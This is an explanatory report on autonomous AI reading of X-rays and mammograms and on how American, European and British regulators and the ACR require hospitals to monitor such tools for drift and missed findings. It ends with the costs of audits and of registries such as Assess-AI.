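The hospital would also be less likely to find the fault. Departments normally learn from discrepancies, such as when a second radiologist disagrees with the first report, but an autonomously cleared scan has no radiologist's report to disagree with. Nash and colleagues therefore suggest that radiologists read a random selection of cleared X-rays. These audits take some of the time the tool was supposed to save, and a small audit could easily miss a fault that affects only one scanner.

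If radiologists see mainly abnormal X-rays, their work becomes more tiring and they may become less confident about calling a scan normal. Trainees need normal X-rays to learn what normal looks like. Nash and colleagues suggest keeping some normal scans in radiologists' lists and giving others to trainees, which again reduces the time saved.

They also found no established rule for who is accountable when an autonomous tool makes a mistake. Manufacturers' instructions usually make the healthcare professional responsible for decisions, which is hard to apply when no professional has looked at the scan. The hospital that chose autonomous reading and the company that sold the tool for that purpose would have to share responsibility, and they should agree on how to divide it before the tool reads its first scan. Nash and colleagues want hospitals to label AI-generated reports, let patients opt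 out, and explain how to get a radiologist's opinion.

Some hospitals may be able to reduce delays without removing the radiologist. SimonMed reports that the average wait for a report on an X-ray with a fracture fell from about two days to under eight hours after it used AI to move likely fractures up the worklist. Waits for X-rays without fractures also fell. These are the company's own figures, and they compare different years, so other changes may have contributed.

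SimonMed is also exploring autonomous chest X-ray reports. After the company adapted its model to local scans, sensitivity for lung nodules rose from 62.6 to 80.8 percent. At this level, the model would still miss nearly one nodule in five if it worked alone.

### Proposals for breast screening

Screening is an obvious candidate for autonomous reading because nearly all mammograms are normal. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a Norwegian study of 30,724 examinations with digital breast tomosynthesis, which takes X-rays from several angles. The study's researchers propose having AI read every examination first and send only the high-risk ones to radiologists. In their retrospective test, this would have reduced human reading by about 70 percent and missed 2.7 percent of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening.

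Norway normally uses two readers for each examination, so giving every woman one human reader would only halve the work. A 70 percent reduction would leave at least 40 percent of women with no human reader, and as many as 70 percent if two radiologists read each remaining examination. In the Swedish MASAI trial, by contrast, at least one radiologist read every mammogram.

In a programme that finds 108 cancers a year, missing 2.7 percent would leave about three women a year with an undetected cancer that radiologists would have found. The AI might also find some cancers that radiologists miss, so the overall result could be better. But nobody acts on the AI's extra alarms in a retrospective study, so this kind of study can't show how many women would be diagnosed earlier because of them. A French study in the same journal issue examines the reverse arrangement, in which AI rechecks mammograms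 that radiologists have called normal or benign. This keeps the human reading and can add detections, but it doesn't reduce radiologists' workload.

The chief executive of NYC Health + Hospitals, the largest public hospital system in the United States, told a conference that the system could replace "a great deal of radiologists" with AI and save a lot of money if regulations allowed it, according to Semafor's *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* (April 2026). He also said that AI was better than people at finding breast cancers.

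The screening trials don't establish that claim, since MASAI tested radiologists working with AI and not AI alone. AJMC, citing an interview with a researcher, says that AI working independently has found fewer cancers than one or two radiologists. Newer tools may do better, but a hospital would need a prospective trial without human readers to find out. The hospital would also save less than the radiologists' salaries, because it would still have to pay people to audit cleared scans, read scans for patients who opt out, and take over if the tool failed.

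## What regulators and professional bodies require

A company usually has to show evidence to a regulator, or to an organisation the regulator has approved, before any hospital can buy its AI tool for reading scans. The rules after that are looser and apply mostly to the company, although the hospital replaces the scanners and sees the patients.

### Clearance in the United States

Most radiology AI reaches the American market through the 510(k) procedure, named after a section of the device law. The company must show that its device is substantially equivalent to a predicate, an earlier device already legally on sale. The two must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not make the new device less safe or effective. For a bleed-detection tool, the company might run the software on a few hundred stored head CTs with known diagnoses and compare the results with the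 predicate's. The FDA cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices this way in 2025, according to Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*.

A new type of tool has no predicate, so the FDA can classify it through a route called De Novo, and later products can then use it as their predicate. PolicyRisk's *FDA Eases Path for AI Radiology Tools* describes a June 2026 De Novo order for measurement software with a pre-approved plan for updates. The path for later products is easier than De Novo, but each one still needs a 510(k).

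Clearance can't tell a hospital how well the tool will work on its own scanners. Coombs, Cook and Nierengarten (2026), in *ARCH‑AI + Assess‑AI*, write that hospitals remain responsible for checking this themselves. (Two of the three work for the American College of Radiology, or ACR, which sells a monitoring service that the article recommends.)

### A petition to skip the review

In October 2025, the developer Harrison.ai asked the FDA to exempt four types of radiology software, including triage and detection tools, from 510(k) review under certain conditions. A company with clearance for one product could have sold others of the same type without review, after assessing the risks itself and choosing a monitoring plan to match. RSNA objected that the exemption would cover entirely new products, including ones with novel designs, as well as small changes to existing ones.

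The FDA denied the exemption request on 1 April 2026. *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the agency had received more than 45 comments, and Carey says that most opposed the idea. The best evidence in the FDA's reply was its review of every 510(k) it had cleared over several years for one category of detection or diagnosis software. It had put all of them on hold at some point, in each case partly because of problems with the performance tests or their results, even though many of the companies already had an earlier clearance. Their experience evidently hadn't taught them to test a new product properly, though a hold doesn't show that a product was dangerous.

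The petition also claimed that radiologists readily detect changes in such software that could affect its safety, either by looking at the images or through routine testing. Carey reports that the FDA rejected this claim. A wrong diagnosis by the reader and the tool may go unnoticed until it has harmed the patient. With a suspicious mammogram, a doctor often can't tell a true alarm from a false one without a biopsy. The FDA's position is more realistic than the five radiology societies' 2024 statement, which said that users typically catch a tool's failures before the report is final.

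Therefore, none of the four types is exempt, but some AI is used without clearance for other reasons. Mosaic's models, for example, draft reports for tens of thousands of examinations a day under a research protocol.

### American rules after sale

The FDA suggested predetermined change control plans instead of an exemption. In such a plan, the company describes the changes it expects to make to its tool, how it will test each one and what could go wrong. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the company can make those changes later without a new 510(k). For instance, a plan might allow the company to retrain the tool on images from a new scanner if sensitivity on a fixed test set stays above 90 percent.

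These plans cover only the company's changes to its own software, so they don't apply when a hospital upgrades a scanner and the AI tool stays the same. A plan could also allow an update that helps some patients at the expense of others, as happened with the screening tool tested in Norway, because a test of overall sensitivity would show little change.

Hospitals have a narrower duty to report incidents than manufacturers do. They must report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer, but they don't have to report a malfunction that injured nobody. Reports from either are unlikely to reveal a gradual loss of sensitivity.

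According to *On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging*, American radiology practices have no obligation to monitor AI performance continuously, and the FDA's oversight after sale focuses mainly on incident reports, general device safety and studies it requires of particular products. In *Measuring and Evaluating Artificial Intelligence-enabled Medical Device Performance in the Real World* (2025 docket), the FDA requested public comment on how to measure performance in daily use and how to detect drift through changes in inputs and outputs. The FDA says these questions are not proposed or final rules.

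The FDA refused the exemption partly because monitoring after sale has limitations. That is a good reason to keep the review before sale. It is also a reason to improve monitoring, because the review can't detect a fault that begins two years later.

Mammography is a partial exception. Federal quality rules require a facility to follow up its positive mammograms. If the facility learns that a woman it examined has since developed breast cancer, it must also review her earlier mammograms, which can reveal a cancer that both the AI tool and the reader missed.

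### Where the 9 percent figure comes from

Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9 percent of FDA-registered AI tools had a surveillance plan. The figure almost certainly comes from *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan and colleagues, 2024). They examined the FDA's public documents on 692 devices authorised between 1995 and 2023, and found that 9.0 percent included a prospective study for surveillance after sale.

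The finding means that a hospital usually can't learn from the public documents whether anyone is measuring the tool's accuracy in use. Companies may still monitor the other 91 percent without saying so in a public summary, since a plan can cover more than a study, and every manufacturer must handle complaints and report serious events.

### How European law divides the work

In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation requires most diagnostic software to have a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that assesses devices before sale. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* describes the regulation as one source of manufacturers' duty to monitor their devices after sale. Manufacturers must write a surveillance plan, produce regular reports and notify the authorities of serious incidents, normally within 15 days and sooner if a patient has died.

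The manufacturer must also report a statistically significant rise in less serious incidents. This rule is useful for harms that appear only across many patients, but someone must first recognise each incident. The regulation requires little of hospitals in reporting incidents. It calls on member states to encourage health professionals to report suspected incidents, and national laws may require more.

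The AI Act, a separate law, adds duties for hospitals. It treats an AI medical device as high-risk if the device needs a notified body's assessment, and divides the work roughly as follows:

| | Developer | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Design the tool so that people can understand its limits, overrule it and remain aware of automation bias | Give the job to trained people with the authority to do it |
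| Monitoring | Collect and analyse performance data throughout the tool's life | Follow the instructions, monitor the tool and tell the developer about risks |
| Serious incidents | Report injuries under the device regulation and breaches of fundamental rights under the AI Act | Tell the developer at once, then the authorities |
| Records | Build in automatic logs | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |

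A hospital must also suspend a tool if it has reason to think the tool presents a risk. It must make sure that any input data it controls suit the tool's purpose. This could be read as requiring a check after a scanner upgrade, though the Act doesn't mention scanners.

Automation bias is the only hidden harm the Act names, but making image readers aware of it may not help much. In a randomised trial, doctors trained in AI literacy still followed wrong advice. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is also much too short for breast screening, where many missed cancers are found two or three years later.

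These duties don't apply yet. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, they were due to start on 2 August 2027, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, moved the date to 2 August 2028. (The National Law Review's July 2026 article on the law also gives a date of 2 December 2027, which is for other high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants.) A tool already on sale by 2 August 2028 generally stays outside the high-risk rules until its developer changes the design significantly. A hospital that buys a tool in early 2028 could therefore use it for years without taking on the duties in the table.

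Even the 2028 date may not hold for medical devices. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed moving them to a part of the Act where most of the high-risk duties don't apply directly. The Medical Device Regulation still applies in the meantime.

### The British position

Britain has no general AI law, but the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency regulates AI tools that diagnose disease as medical devices. Since June 2025, manufacturers selling in Great Britain have had to run a surveillance system for devices in use and report serious incidents, under rules similar to the EU's. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules.

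The NHS standard DCB0160 requires English hospitals to assess the risks of new health software before using it and to keep that assessment up to date. American hospitals have no such duty. The standard obliges a hospital to consider what happens if a tool misses a bleed, but it sets no minimum accuracy and doesn't require an audit of cleared scans. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* also mentions a British standard, BS 30440, and the evidence standards of the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE). Both describe monitoring as important, but neither is a law.

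The rules may change. In September 2025, the regulator set up a national commission to advise on a new framework for AI in healthcare.

### The American practice parameter

American hospitals now have detailed guidance on work the law leaves to them. In May 2026, the ACR's council approved a practice parameter for imaging AI, written with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM). SIIM (2026) calls it the industry's first comprehensive "operating manual" for using AI in clinical workflows.

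According to the announcement by the American College of Radiology (2026), a facility should:

- set up a governance group with clinical, technical and compliance leaders
- keep an inventory of its AI tools, with their versions and intended uses
- test each tool locally before use and track the results
- monitor tools for drift and safety problems, and define stop rules for them
- follow the federal privacy and security rules

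A draft of the American College of Radiology's *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)* recommends that a practice's AI governance group include at least one physician qualified to use the tools. Developers should not take part in decisions about their own products, and a physician who wants a new tool should present it to the group but not be a member. The draft also calls for the practice to agree on what counts as acceptable performance before a local test, with criteria suited to its patients and subgroups.

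For each tool, the draft's inventory also includes when it came into use, the rules for sending scans to it, local test results and monitoring data. After a fault, these records would help a hospital work out which patients to check. Under the draft, manufacturers should also notify customers before releasing a new version.

The announcement gives no threshold for a stop rule. This is reasonable because a tool that reorders a worklist can do less damage than one that clears mammograms. But a hospital could satisfy the guidance with a rule so lax that it would never withdraw a tool.

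The draft ACR parameter describes itself as an educational tool, not a legal standard of care. American courts have differed on how much weight such documents deserve. In 2003, an Arizona judge wrote that published standards can help determine what a doctor owed a patient, but in 2013 Iowa's Supreme Court refused to treat an older ACR standard as a national rule on who may perform a procedure. A hospital that ignores the parameter breaks no law, but it might have to justify that decision in court.

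### Recognition now, accreditation later

Since June 2024, the ACR has also run a recognition programme called ARCH-AI. Facilities receive a badge if they attest that they meet its criteria for governance, testing and monitoring. Coombs and colleagues say the criteria are deliberately not prescriptive, so that each organisation can adapt them. Patients can't tell from the badge how closely a facility monitors its AI, which could mean auditing 3,000 scans a year or looking at a chart once a month.

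Formal accreditation could be stricter. Radiology Business' *American College of Radiology to launch AI accreditation program* explains that the ACR needed a practice parameter before it could accredit anyone, and also needs enough experts to act as peer reviewers. The ACR plans to retire ARCH-AI once accreditation exists. AuntMinnie's *SIIM* reports that in May 2026 the council backed developing the programme, and cites a 2025 paper that forecast final approval in spring 2027.

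### A registry that compares hospitals

One ARCH-AI criterion is contributing to Assess-AI, the ACR's registry for AI tools in clinical use. The ACR therefore sells a service that meets one of its own criteria, although it is a non-profit society and no commercial registry of this size seems to exist.

According to the American College of Radiology's *Assess-AI FAQs*, a hospital sends the registry details of the scan and scanner, the AI result, the patient's demographic data and the text of the radiology report. The hospital first removes identifying information, except for the date of the scan. A language model then reads each report and answers a question such as whether the radiologist reported a bleed. The registry compares this answer with the AI result and calculates concordance, the share of cases in which the two agree. A hospital can compare its concordance with the national figure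 and with similar facilities. Staff can also view the images from cases of disagreement on the hospital's own system.

Twenty-six health systems with 171 facilities were enrolled in June 2026. The ACR lists twelve uses, including bleeds in the head, blood clots in the lungs and breast density, but not detecting cancer on mammograms.

Pooling results from many hospitals makes some patterns much easier to see. Suppose an upgrade to one scanner model lowers a tool's sensitivity from 90 to 80 percent, and each hospital scans 50 patients with bleeds a year on that model. The tool's misses at each hospital rise from 5 to 10 a year. If radiologists accept the tool's wrong result in half of those cases and overlook 10 percent of the remaining bleeds, they catch two or three of the tool's misses a year before the upgrade and four or five after it. No single hospital could distinguish that increase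 from chance. Across 20 hospitals with the same upgrade, the number of misses caught rises from 45 to 90 a year, which is far too large a change to be chance. Coombs and colleagues give a similar example, in which staff find a drop in concordance by filtering the results by scanner and software version.

However, the registry can't detect findings that both the radiologist and the tool miss. The American College of Radiology calls the findings taken from reports "surrogate ground truth", partly to acknowledge that language models make mistakes. National comparisons don't reveal these misses either, because radiologists at the other hospitals may also be following the tool.

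This also affects stop rules, because the more radiologists trust a tool, the worse it can get before the hospital stops using it. Suppose a hospital decides to withdraw a tool if its sensitivity, measured against the radiology reports, falls below 90 percent. If radiologists follow half of the tool's misses and overlook 10 percent of the rest, the rule takes effect when the true sensitivity falls to about 80 percent. If they follow four fifths of the misses, the true sensitivity has to fall to about 62 percent.

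Tessa Cook, who chaired the parameter's writing committee, said in June 2026 that the ACR was working on better reference standards through links to electronic health records. If these links include later diagnoses, the registry could find some of the shared misses, but hospitals would have to wait for those diagnoses.

### Hidden harms the rules don't reach

Requirements now cover drift after a scanner upgrade better than any other harm that readers can't see, at least on paper. They cover poor performance in subgroups less well. A registry can sort results by age, sex or scanner, but not by a feature that nobody records, such as the chest drains that made a pneumothorax model look accurate. The FDA's premarket review could find such a weakness only if somebody knew to look for it.

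The rules cover a tool's influence on its readers even less. Under the draft parameter, practices "may" monitor how often radiologists override a tool, but need not. A blinded audit of cleared scans would help show whether a low override rate was justified, but neither the American device rules nor the ACR's announcement requires one.

Image reconstruction is the largest gap. The FDA clears these products before sale, but *On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging* notes that the agency's January 2025 draft guidance on AI devices doesn't use the word "hallucination", although it covers erroneous outputs in general. The draft practice parameter excludes AI that runs only on the scanner, such as software that speeds up MRI or reconstructs CT images. Assess-AI couldn't easily fill the gap, because reconstruction software produces an image and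 no diagnosis to compare with a report.

Medical physicists already check scanners, and the ACR has separate accreditation programmes for CT and MRI. These checks are good at finding blur, noise and distortion, which is an argument for leaving reconstruction out. But a test object with a few simple shapes can't show whether reconstruction software would erase an unusual lesion in a patient.

### Who pays in a small hospital

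Joining Assess-AI costs $1,500 to $12,500, depending on the number of radiologists and imaging locations, plus a one-time $500 if the hospital isn't already in the ACR's registries. The fee schedule doesn't state whether the larger fee is yearly. That fee works out to $500 per radiologist for a practice with three radiologists in one location, and $125 per radiologist for a group with 100 radiologists and more than 55 locations.

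The fee is probably the smaller part of the cost. Somebody has to connect the registry's software to the hospital's systems, investigate disagreements and reread scans. If a radiologist's time costs $200 an hour (an invented figure), a blinded audit of 300 scans at five minutes each costs $5,000, and an audit of 3,000 costs $50,000. Coombs and colleagues expect the work to be heaviest when a tool is new and after changes to scanners or software. A small hospital goes through the same changes but has fewer patients to spread the cost over.

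Under American device law, the hospital has to pay for monitoring the tool. In Europe, the manufacturer must pay for its own monitoring of the tool, but the hospital must also monitor how it uses the tool once the AI Act's duties apply. A hospital that can't afford this monitoring has little choice except to use the tool unchecked or do without it, and doing without it could also harm patients if the tool works well.

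It would help if hospitals using the same tool shared the cost of auditing it. If the tool reads a million scans a year across all its customers, a $50,000 audit adds 5 cents to the price of each scan. The same audit adds $10 per scan for a hospital that does 5,000 scans a year and pays for it alone. The simplest way to share the cost would be to include it in the licence fee. The company that sells the tool shouldn't choose the scans or the auditors, since it has a reason not to find faults, but a registry could choose both. Each hospital would still have to pay for a small test after its own scanner upgrades, because an audit drawn from a million scans might include only a handful of its patients.
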